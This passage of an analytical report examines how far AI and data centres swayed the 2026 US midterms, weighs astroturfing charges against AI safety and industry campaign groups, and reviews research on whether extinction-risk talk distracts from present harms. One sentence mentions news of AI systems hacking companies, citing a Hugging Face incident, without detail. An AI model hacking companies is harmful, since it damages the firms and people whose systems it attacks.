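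| AP-NORC, in Boston 25 News | Rated each issue as a priority for the next Congress | About 40% high priority |
| NBC News October poll, in Reason | Chose the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| *New York Times* and Siena, in Cato Institute | Chose the most important issue for their vote | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, in Mills | Chose what drove their vote | 1% |

The subheading of Reason's article overstates the exit poll by calling data centres "a top issue" for a majority of voters. Only 23% gave them the highest rating. By comparison, more than half of voters called corruption crucial (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*).

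Neither kind of question measures how many votes AI changed. A voter may call an issue crucial even if she settled on her candidate long before she heard about data centres. If she can choose only one issue, the answer leaves out any others that swayed a close decision. Reason also argues that people fear data centres mainly because of electricity prices, so some of them probably answered "cost of living" when they had to choose. In August, Cygnal's *Poll* (2026) itself listed data centres among the forces shaping the electorate, along with turnout, populism, distrust and economic frustration.

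If one in twenty of the voters who called AI and data centres crucial switched candidates over those issues, they would make up just over 1% of all voters. That could change the result of a close race, but not of a national landslide.

### Local votes on data centres

In ten states, people could vote on data centres directly, without weighing them against a candidate's party or other positions. They voted for restrictions or against new development almost everywhere, but the published counts differ. Mills gives 40 of 41 local measures, using figures from the election website Ballotpedia. The Center for AI Safety gives 44 of 45. Lundry, who built a tracker for these votes, gives 46 of 47 in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). Mills and Lundry both identify the exception as Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public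 hearing for large industrial projects.

The Center for AI Safety counted only contests with complete results, so its 45 may be Lundry's list without two unfinished contests. Ballotpedia seems to have used a narrower definition. Ballotpedia and Lundry both count 13 proposals to allow or support data centres that voters rejected, but Ballotpedia counts 27 successful restrictions and Lundry counts 33, so Lundry's six extra measures all appear to be restrictions. Some of the six may also have covered other kinds of development, since nine measures on Lundry's list did not use the words "data center" on the ballot.

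Ohio had 21 of Lundry's 47 measures. The Cato Institute cites that total as a reason not to read too much into the results, and notes that the restrictions ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Cato is right that votes concentrated in one state are weaker evidence about the country than votes spread across it. Four of the Ohio measures came from a single dispute in Wilmington, where residents collected signatures to overturn the rezoning of about 546 acres. About 80% voted to overturn each rezoning, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

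The local measures drew only about 260,000 votes in total, 73% of them for restricting data centres. Such measures often reach the ballot because residents have already organised against a project, so the results could overstate opposition elsewhere. Any overstatement was apparently small, because 76% of voters in the national exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

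Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, sees little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these local votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

### Did AI win votes for Democrats?

Voters who rated AI and data centres crucial or a major factor favoured Democrats by 65% to 33%. AI may have moved some of them towards the Democrats, but the same split would appear if it had changed nobody's vote and Democratic voters were more likely to call it important.

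A rough calculation shows how the split in the exit poll could have arisen even if talk of AI changed nobody's vote. Yeni Safak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) reports an estimate by the pollster J.L. Partners that Democrats led by 13 points nationally, which would be roughly 56% to 43%. If 65% of Democratic voters and 43% of Republican voters called AI important, then of every 100 voters, about 36 would be Democrats who called it important and about 18 would be Republicans who did. That two-to-one ratio is almost exactly the split in the exit poll.

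Democratic voters had reason to call data centres an important issue, because their candidates kept raising it. HeadTopics' *Democrats who oppose AI data centres win key midterm races across US* reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centres, and that Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one. A loyal Democrat who had watched those advertisements for months could sincerely tell a pollster that data centres mattered to her vote, even if she had always intended to vote Democratic.

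In August 2026, survey researchers polled 1,000 adults. Those who opposed data centres in their communities preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that opposition was still linked to support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

This is better evidence than the raw split, but it does not show which came first. Trump was the most prominent defender of data centres, so people who had turned against him over prices or the Iran war may have turned against data centres too. Two independents with the same ideology can still differ greatly in how angry they are with the president.

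Reason also cites an analysis posted on X the day after the election that found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. This suggests that the issue did not reliably win votes, but candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to use it. The magazine also suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out once Republicans had turned against data centres too.

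Trump and the economy explain more of the result than concern about AI does. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on the president, and Boak and colleagues stress inflation, for which voters blamed him. Democrats gained among very different groups at once. According to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big* (2026), Latinos and Asian Americans each moved 21 points towards them compared with 2024, men moved 16, and voters under 30 moved 34. Many young people who lean Republican probably stayed at home, which could explain the shift among young voters without any effect from AI, although young adults are also the age group most critical of AI on several measures.

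J.L. Partners attributes 10 points of the 15-point national swing to turnout and only five to people changing sides. Its founding director said Republicans would have lost both houses even if nobody had changed sides. If he is right, concern about AI could have changed control of Congress only by affecting who voted. No published poll seems to have tested whether it affected turnout in this way.

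### The Republicans who lost

A second argument that AI influenced the vote is based on the losing candidates' records. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claims that the lawmakers most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. It uses a scorecard that rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when the article came out, 13 were boosters.

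That claim depends on the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, which the article does not give. If 87% of those who kept their seats were boosters too, their position on AI made no visible difference. If 80% were, chance alone would produce about 12 boosters among 15 losers. The result would be striking only if boosters were much rarer among the winners. If half the winners were boosters, the probability of finding 13 or more boosters among 15 losers by chance would be about 1 in 270.

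Many of the survivors were probably data-centre boosters. On the scorecard, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres, which counts as leaning towards the boosters, and Democrats averaged 1.97. The parties' averages were close on the other four subjects, including safety and regulation.

Newsweek published its list on 4 November, before all the results were in. Gabe Evans is the only Colorado Republican among the 13 boosters it names, and only two other House Republicans had lost by then. KUNC's *5 major takeaways from an election 2026 exit poll in Colorado* (2026) reports that three Colorado Republicans lost their seats, all close to Trump, as their districts swung 10 points or more towards Democrats. Jeff Hurd, the only one to keep his seat, had broken with the president on tariffs and health care subsidies. In a poll of 606 Colorado voters, nearly half said they meant their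 vote for Congress to signal opposition to Trump.

Since Trump supports the AI industry, a high booster score may partly measure loyalty to him. A fair test would compare Republicans who won with Republicans who lost, after accounting for how often each had sided with the president. The comparison should be between equally competitive districts, because most members in safe seats would have been re-elected whatever they thought about AI.

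### Why AI became a higher priority

Voters seem to have given AI more weight as the year went on. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that the share naming it as a priority rose from 7% to 21% in a year. Respondents could presumably name several priorities, because polls that allow only one answer find far fewer people choosing AI. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports one of the project's surveys, which covered 1,000 registered voters in December 2025. With samples of that size, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about three points, so the rise is almost certainly real.

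Over the same period, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed in Pew's polls. People who were already worried apparently started to treat the issue as more important. Campaigners need that shift, but events other than their campaigns could have caused it.

Worry about jobs is one possible cause. In the *Newsweek* webinar that Mills covers, Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates, described young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun. News of AI systems hacking companies may also have contributed, although most participants in Engagious's dial tests had not heard of the Hugging Face incident.

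Candidates also talked about AI much more, mostly about data centres. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* study that found a dramatic change between 2024 and 2026 in how candidates wrote about data centres online. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports the newspaper's finding that candidates in at least 45 states had mentioned AI on their websites, and that data centres made up by far the largest share of the AI policies they discussed. The $380 million that campaigns spent on advertisements mentioning data centres was nearly fifty times the full budget of Protect What's Human. It was also a little over three times what Public First and Leading the Future together spent on the midterms, which was roughly $117 million based on figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110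 Million Midterm Fight*.

Researchers can't isolate campaigners' effect by subtracting the effect of candidates' messages, because the two can overlap. Advocacy groups want candidates to talk about AI, and some write language for them to use. If a group led a candidate to raise the subject, subtracting the effect of her advertisements would also subtract part of the group's effect.

A researcher could get further by comparing places. Protect What's Human began in five states in February 2026. She could measure how much the share of people naming AI as a priority rose in those states, and subtract the rise in similar states where the campaign did not advertise:

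campaign effect = (launch states after − before) − (comparison states after − before)

If the share rose from 7% to 24% in the launch states and from 7% to 21% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be three points. This estimate is valid only if both groups of states would have changed equally without the campaign, which is doubtful here. Among the launch states, Maine held seven local votes on data centre moratoriums, and Michigan had a Senate race in which Abdul El-Sayed campaigned against data centres.

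Television markets allow a closer comparison. Some counties get their television from stations in a neighbouring state, so voters there see different advertisements from other voters in their own state but choose among the same statewide candidates. A researcher could compare those counties with adjacent ones in the same state.

Existing polls are too small to reliably detect a three-point effect. For an 80% chance of detecting one, a researcher would need about 4,000 people in each of the four groups in the formula. About 9% of Americans live in the five launch states, so a national survey of 1,000 people includes only about 90 of their residents.

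### How each side explains the result

Brad Carson of Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to NDTV Profit. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as rising energy prices and corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs". The exit polls give his view some support. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them.

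Lori Lodes, who runs the environmental advocacy group Climate Power, said data centres had "defined affordability" for voters. Her group released an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The poll may well be accurate, but voters can trust a party more on an issue without basing their vote on it. For example, a voter who trusts Democrats on everything would also trust them on data centres.

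Some industry figures say the result reflected voters' views of Trump, not AI. Leading the Future could also point to its record. By the time NDTV Profit reported, 41 of the 48 candidates it backed had won, many of them in safe seats. Its spokesman did not dispute that regulation might come, but said it would need 60 votes in the Senate and a broad coalition.

Republicans disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Buchanan played down AI as a motive, but he said that when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The Republican Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who later lost. The day after the election, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to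 support a national moratorium on data centres (The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*). Greg Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidates for governor and senator in Texas, had turned against data centres before election day, but both lost. Voters may not have believed them, or may have been voting based on their views of Trump.

The Cato Institute concludes that AI was on many voters' minds but was not a defining issue for many of them. Cato generally opposes AI regulation, so it has reason to play down the backlash, but its description fits the polls better than Carson's. Lundry similarly calls the midterms an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see.

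Politicians may still act as if concern about AI decided votes. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor examined by one tracking project, 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres and 12 support bans or moratoriums, according to HeadTopics. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending. If he is right, the belief that AI decides elections could help campaigners even if concern about AI changed few votes in this one.

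### Existential risk as a motive

These results don't show how many people voted because they feared that AI could kill or disempower humanity. SSRS combined AI and data centres in one question, so voters worried about extinction and voters worried about their water supply could give the same answer. Even the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, says it is difficult to evaluate how much concern about catastrophic risk affected people's decisions.

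The polls that allowed one answer give a rough upper limit on the share of voters whose most important issue was extinction from AI. If between 1% and 3% chose AI or data centres, the share who chose them because of extinction must be smaller. These polls don't show how many other voters gave extinction some weight. In October, a third of adults told ABC's pollsters that AI brought a high risk of human extinction, and some of them may have preferred a candidate who took that risk seriously.

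The reasons people gave for opposing data centres suggest that catastrophe was seldom their main concern. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which could be a concern about losing control of AI or about ordinary reliability.

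Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech on election night, when he accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while they warned about the technology they were creating. But people had already voted, and he was criticising the executives' wealth and hypocrisy as much as the danger. Pollsters could learn more in 2028 by asking voters who call AI crucial to explain in their own words what worries them about it.

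## Are these campaigns astroturf?

In July 2026, more than three months before voters in ten states turned against data centres, supporters of the AI industry were already claiming that rich donors had bought the opposition movement and passed it off as grassroots. Campaigners make similar accusations against the industry.

An accusation of astroturfing combines several claims, some of which may be true and others false. They concern who paid for the campaign, whether the public could find that out, who decides what the campaign demands, and whether unpaid people take part. The charge is justified when organisers conceal a sponsor or manufacture participation. Outside money alone does not justify it, because nearly every campaign needs some.

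Nobody seems to have documented fake public participation in the campaigns on AI like that in the US dispute over net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. In 2021 the New York attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments a federal agency had received about the rules were fake. Contractors for a campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student on the opposite side submitted another 7.7 million.

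### How Humans First began

Humans First, a different organisation from Humans in Control, has faced the most detailed accusations of any AI campaign group. Jordan Schachtel, who supports the AI industry, made the original charge in March 2026 in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He reported that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal had incorporated Humans First in California some months earlier, while they worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Two months later they incorporated a companion lobbying organisation.

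Fox News Digital examined the incorporation records of Humans First and found the centre's staff listed as the group's initial employees. According to the extract from the Fox investigation in Townhall (2026), the centre also lent the group its start-up capital, which NBC News had reported first.

Humans First began as a bipartisan project. Its co-founders included Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*. In March, dozens of people met in a New York church hall. The organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later, Humans First announced that it was now a movement of "grassroots conservatives" with a new chair, Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader who had helped organise the rally that preceded the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Dossier reported that the progressive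 staff would leave to form their own organisation.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the bipartisan version was a great idea in theory but that left and right work too differently. Schachtel thinks the change proves the group was never a movement, because real members would have revolted. He has a point about its size, since in March the group seems to have been mostly staff and a few dozen sympathisers, with few members to object. But a change of strategy does not prove that a small organisation is fake.

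### Whether the public knew

According to Schachtel, the group's first website did not say who had incorporated the group. Anyone at a town hall in those months would have had to look up company records to learn that a San Francisco nonprofit was behind it. This is the best evidence for the charge of astroturfing, because the centre could easily have put its name on the project. It already campaigns under its own name through the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4).

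The group has since been more open, at least when journalists ask. Kremer told the Washington Examiner in May that Humans First had been spun out before she joined. Her colleague Kylie Jane Kremer described the group to a Utah television station as an AI safety organisation and said "that's actually how we started" (Fox 13's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Box Elder County*).

E&E News' *The right rises against data centers* called Humans First "the group [Kremer] founded", and Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) called her a co-founder, but she became chair several months after Zhang and Agarwal incorporated the group. It is unclear whether the mistake came from Humans First or the reporters. The group had an obvious reason not to correct it, since a Tea Party veteran has more appeal as the founder of a conservative movement than two employees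 of an AI safety nonprofit.

Critics also trace the money further back, to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and large donor to Democrats. Schachtel says that Moskovitz's grantmaking organisation, Coefficient Giving, has given the Center for AI Safety more than $12 million. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the centre nothing for several years and that Humans First had "not taken any money from him". Coefficient's published grants to the centre include $5.16 million in 2022 and about $4 million in 2023, which fits her account fairly well. Some of his money may have reached Humans First through the loan, but that would not make him its sponsor.

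### Who decides what it asks for

Lenders have some influence over an organisation until it repays them, and its founders usually choose its first leaders. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a letter published by Humans First that urged the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. AI safety groups had wanted mandatory testing for years.

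The group's later decisions look more like Kremer's own. It moved on to data centres, a subject that ControlAI deliberately avoids. At the end of its bus tour it presented a 13-point charter about local control and citizens' rights, including a refusal to let data centres be used for unconstitutional surveillance (Al Bayan). *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the "America First" platform that the group published in October. Its export controls would suit the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose stated aims include keeping the United States ahead in AI, but its visa restrictions sound much more like Kremer's part of the Republican Party.

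Schachtel also calls Humans First a vehicle for censorship, because he expects its progressive founders to write the safety standards. None of the group's best-known demands concern what chatbots may say. His broader suspicion, that the founders still direct the group, is harder to rule out. It would help to know who appoints the board, what the loan requires and whether the group has repaid it. If Kremer kept her job after taking a position that the centre publicly opposed, that would be good evidence of the group's independence.

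### Who came to the protests

In June, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported plans for rallies in at least 13 places in five states. On 18 July, Humans First claimed 142 protests in 42 states. That is very fast growth for an organisation with few members.

Humans First most likely reached 142 protests by recruiting people who were already organising. *142 manifestations contre les centres de données IA* (2026) cites a count by the research project Data Center Watch of 833 active opposition groups in 49 states, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Signing up about one in six of these groups could have been enough. In the first quarter of 2026, before Kremer took over, opponents blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth almost $130 billion.

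Two organisers of US data centre protests had their own reasons to take part and did not need to be paid to care about the subject. The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026) describes one as a first-time activist in Texas who calls herself a "political nomad", and the other as a left-leaning organiser in California's Imperial County, where a proposed data centre could take 260 million gallons of water a year from the Colorado River.

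*The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats. According to the Fox summary reproduced in Instapundit's *ASTROTURF ALL THE WAY DOWN* (2026), the organisers included a chapter of the Illinois Green Party and a Georgia group founded to resist Trump's agenda, and a member of the Party for Socialism and Liberation was a featured speaker. These facts seriously weaken the claim that the protests were a conservative uprising. They are much weaker evidence that the protests were fake, because Green Party members who oppose a data centre are protesting about something they believe in.

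The network was also poorly hidden. Fox found the organisers on the protest pages of Humans First's website. Kremer had also told reporters before the protests that anger about data centres was non-partisan, although her group presented the day as a chance for "particularly grassroots conservatives" to be heard. Humans First seems to have wanted the news value of a revolt within Trump's party and accepted help from anyone who offered it.

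Turnout was probably low. Fox reviewed footage from five protests in states including Georgia and South Carolina and saw few people. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, Virginia Heffernan saw dozens of protesters standing in heavy rain (The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*). Steidler concluded from a visit to Charles Town, West Virginia, that Humans First was at best "off to a slow start" (*On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*). There was no protest in nearby Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the country.

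These accounts cover only seven of the 142 sites, and the writers did not choose those seven at random. The group's press agent said the national headcount was still under way. If the average protest drew 30 people, about 4,300 attended in total. That would be more than ten times as many as marched with PauseAI in London in February. Kremer had predicted that the protests would rival the Tea Party rallies of 2009, but 4,300 would be perhaps a hundredth of the attendance at those rallies.

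Small crowds are evidence against the group's claims about its size. If anything, they are also evidence against paid participation, since a sponsor would presumably have paid for a bigger crowd.

A bus tour followed, as Parks (2026) reported on 20 August in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*. Over five weeks the bus covered more than 8,000 miles, made over 35 stops and finished in San Francisco, where it parked outside the offices of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The tour was a professional publicity campaign by a staffed organisation that brought cameras, but it often stopped where residents were already fighting a project. In Box Elder County, Utah, residents had sought a referendum on a large data centre and were suing because the county attorney had rejected their application.

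The evidence therefore supports some of the accusations against Humans First. An AI safety nonprofit created it and initially did too little to make that clear, and many of the people who organised its protests were not conservatives, despite its label. The claim that it manufactured public anger is wrong. *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*, in The New Republic, defends the group on the grounds that effective altruists fostered it to bring conservatives into the fight against data centres and then handed it over, which "sounds like coalition-building, not deceit". This account fits the group's later history better than its beginning. Schachtel's first article, which the magazine is summarising, does not mention data centres, and the group could have built a coalition while disclosing who started it.

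### Who makes the accusation

Most of the accusers side with the AI industry. Townhall quotes Taylor Budowich, founder of the Innovation Council, calling Humans First a "front-group". The council exists to promote President Trump's AI Action Plan, which aims to speed up data centre construction. Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's largest donors, shared a thread calling Humans First socialist. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, promoted Schachtel's first article. Schachtel has argued that data centres power a new industrial revolution.

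Having an interest does not make the accusers wrong, and the account of the group's origins has held up. But they disagree about who is behind the movement. Schachtel blames effective altruists, while the thread Andreessen shared blames socialists. Instapundit, a conservative blog, would not be surprised to find Chinese Communist Party money "in there, too", but offers no evidence.

Fox Business presenter Maria Bartiromo apologised for unsupported claims that China funded opponents of a data centre in Utah. The National Memo's *Data Center Battles Forcing Right-Wing Media To Cover Environmental Justice* (2026) reports that less than a month later, she asked on air who was paying for the July protests, and her guest said there was "clear CCP influence".

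Even Schachtel writes in The Dossier's *Astroturf Exposed* (2026) that the protests drew on "genuine, widespread public concern", though he also says domestic and foreign groups produced it. He accepts that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may sincerely distrust AI, and says the organisers "harvested" such views without creating them. Political organisers of every kind draw on views that people already hold.

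Other accusations rely on much less evidence. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Welborn (2026) mocked a small demonstration in September for its custom T-shirts and robots. Someone paid for the shirts, but that is weak evidence of astroturfing because volunteers can order T-shirts too.

### A few large donors

Critics also make the charge against AI safety advocacy as a whole, which depends on very few donors. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, distributes the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) that the organization had spent about $336 million on AI safety, roughly 12% of its total giving. Much of that money paid for research rather than campaigns.

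In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, endowed the Future of Life Institute with cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. On paper, that is more than eighty times the cost of Protect What's Human. A donor has less influence through an endowment than through yearly grants, because the institute does not have to ask for the money again. The endowment also lets the institute keep campaigning whether or not the public supports it.

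Critics sometimes cite much larger numbers. The Washington Examiner says that effective altruists have spent billions on shaping the debate about AI, and then cites a six-year total of $5.9 billion reported by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's agenda. But that total also covers other political causes, general grantmaking and lobbying, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI.

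The real figures still matter because when a handful of people fund most of the staffed groups in a field, they largely decide which groups survive, and organisations that look independent may all have reason to please the same donor. These donors are fairly open about their funding. Coefficient publishes a database of its grants, and the institute names Buterin on its website. A voter who meets the recipients at a town hall is unlikely to check either, so the recipients also need to say where their money comes from.

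Defenders reply that new causes usually start with patrons. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed American interest groups for a 1983 article and found that most citizens' groups had needed outside money to get started. People who might benefit from a campaign have little reason to pay for it before it exists. Kremer faced the same argument in 2009, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, called the Tea Party astroturf and said that some of the wealthiest people in America were behind it. Rich donors and established organisations did help the Tea Party, but its rallies also drew enough real supporters to affect the next election.

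Polls are a second piece of evidence against the astroturf charge, because they show that concern about AI rose before most of the campaign money arrived. The evidence is especially good for data centres. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 14% of Americans said they would support a data centre for AI projects in their own community. Resistance is also strong in places with few effective altruists. Fortune (2026) reports that Republicans in South Carolina, who control the state's government, introduced a bill to restrict tax incentives and subsidies for data centres.

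This reply does not show that the public supports the campaigns' proposals. Someone who worries about her water supply does not necessarily support requiring federal approval for AI models, let alone banning superintelligence. Funders may not have created the public's concern, but they have a good deal of influence over which remedies reach Congress.

### The industry's campaigns

Build American AI, the nonprofit of the super PAC Leading the Future, does badly on several of the same questions. Its connection to the super PAC is public, but its donors' names are not. Political professionals choose its message, and nothing suggests that volunteers play much part in it. Its patriotic name makes it sound like a citizens' campaign for American jobs, but choosing such a name does not amount to inventing supporters.

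Paying influencers comes closer to astroturfing. *Wired* reported in 2026 that Build American AI was funding social media creators to promote American AI and warn about China's. If creators label these posts as advertisements, followers can see that somebody paid for them, but if the label names only the nonprofit, most won't learn that AI industry investors and executives back it. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also pay creators, so the same standard applies to them.

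The best-documented case of concealment involves Targeted Victory, a consulting firm led by Zac Moffatt, one of Leading the Future's strategists, although it happened before the super PAC existed and had nothing to do with AI. In March 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Meta was paying the firm to turn the public against TikTok. The firm helped to place opinion articles and letters in local newspapers. It replied that its work for Meta was public knowledge. That may have been true of the business relationship, but readers of the articles and letters were not told that Meta was paying for the campaign.

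Humans First's early supporters could also have found the sponsor in public records but had no reason to look. But the newspaper campaign served a company trying to damage a competitor, while the Center for AI Safety had no product to sell.

Apart from Anthropic's gift, the public knows as little about who funds Public First Action as about who funds Build American AI, so voters seem to have little reason to prefer Public First Action on disclosure.

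### What OpenAI's subpoenas found

In 2025, OpenAI tried to find out through the courts who was funding its critics. Musk, a co-founder of the company, was suing it over its plan to change its corporate structure, and OpenAI suspected that he might be funding or coordinating some of its opponents. As part of that case, its lawyers subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the recipients included Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

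Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was reasonable to ask about Encode's funding because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. This is a fair point, since a competitor secretly paying for an opposition campaign would be a clear case of astroturfing. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that the subpoena a sheriff's deputy brought to his home also demanded private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Those messages would have revealed more about Encode's lobbying than about its funding. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

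Calvin said that Musk had not funded Encode, and the Midas Project also denied receiving money from him. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything from the subpoenas that contradicts these denials. Musk did give the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, which the institute announced at the time.

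## Whose agenda do the campaigns serve?

A campaign can have real members and name all its donors, yet still serve someone else's purposes. This is called agenda capture, when one interest comes to decide which problems and remedies a movement or public debate pursues. Some researchers who study discrimination and surveillance argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Technology investors and officials in the Trump administration say that safety rules protect the biggest AI companies. Some people who sympathise with the campaigns fear that allies with other priorities, such as stopping data centres, will take them over. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a company could profit from safety rules without attention being drawn away from discrimination.

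### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

In March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that the signatories worried about imaginary digital minds while companies exploited workers, took other people's data to build products and concentrated power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of powerful AI minds hides the responsibility of the people who choose to build and deploy these systems. Later that year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave examples of existing harms in *Scientific American*, including wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. *Nature* agreed in an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

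*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues from a global South perspective that rich countries try to reduce future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists. It gives the example of Kenya, which had misinformation wars before language models arrived.

All these critics assume that attention is scarce and that talk of extinction draws it away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and doubts most of them. In one version, talk of extinction brings AI more hype and investment, which distract people from its harms. The paper responds that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and that more investment does not by itself prevent work on discrimination. Another version blames the distraction on the prominence of technology executives in the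 debate. The paper concedes that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, though they could do that without mentioning extinction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The 10,800 participants, recruited through Prolific, were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or they read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so the prose was similar across the three subjects.

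The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment to ask | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a significant impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

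After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of comparisons, only the two increases for existential harms and the February increase for immediate harms were clearly larger than chance. The one sign of distraction, the 0.42-point fall in May, narrowly missed their corrected threshold, and the June experiment found a small rise. The June results suggest that any true fall among those participants was no bigger than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The May result can't be dismissed entirely, because half of that sample was British and the June experiment included no Britons.

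This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to bias or job losses. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could call both serious without choosing between them. A legislative committee has to choose which bill gets a hearing, and an editor has to choose which story leads the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, noting that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes is also careful to limit her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

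Agendas seem to compete inside institutions. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Megan Garcia, who spoke at the launch of Protect What's Human, worries about a trade in Congress. She told Axios that bereaved parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for passing a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

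Other evidence points to industry as the bigger obstacle. Colorado passed its law against algorithmic discrimination a year after the statement on extinction. The Justice Department and xAI later sued over the law, but neither did so to give legislators more time for existential risk.

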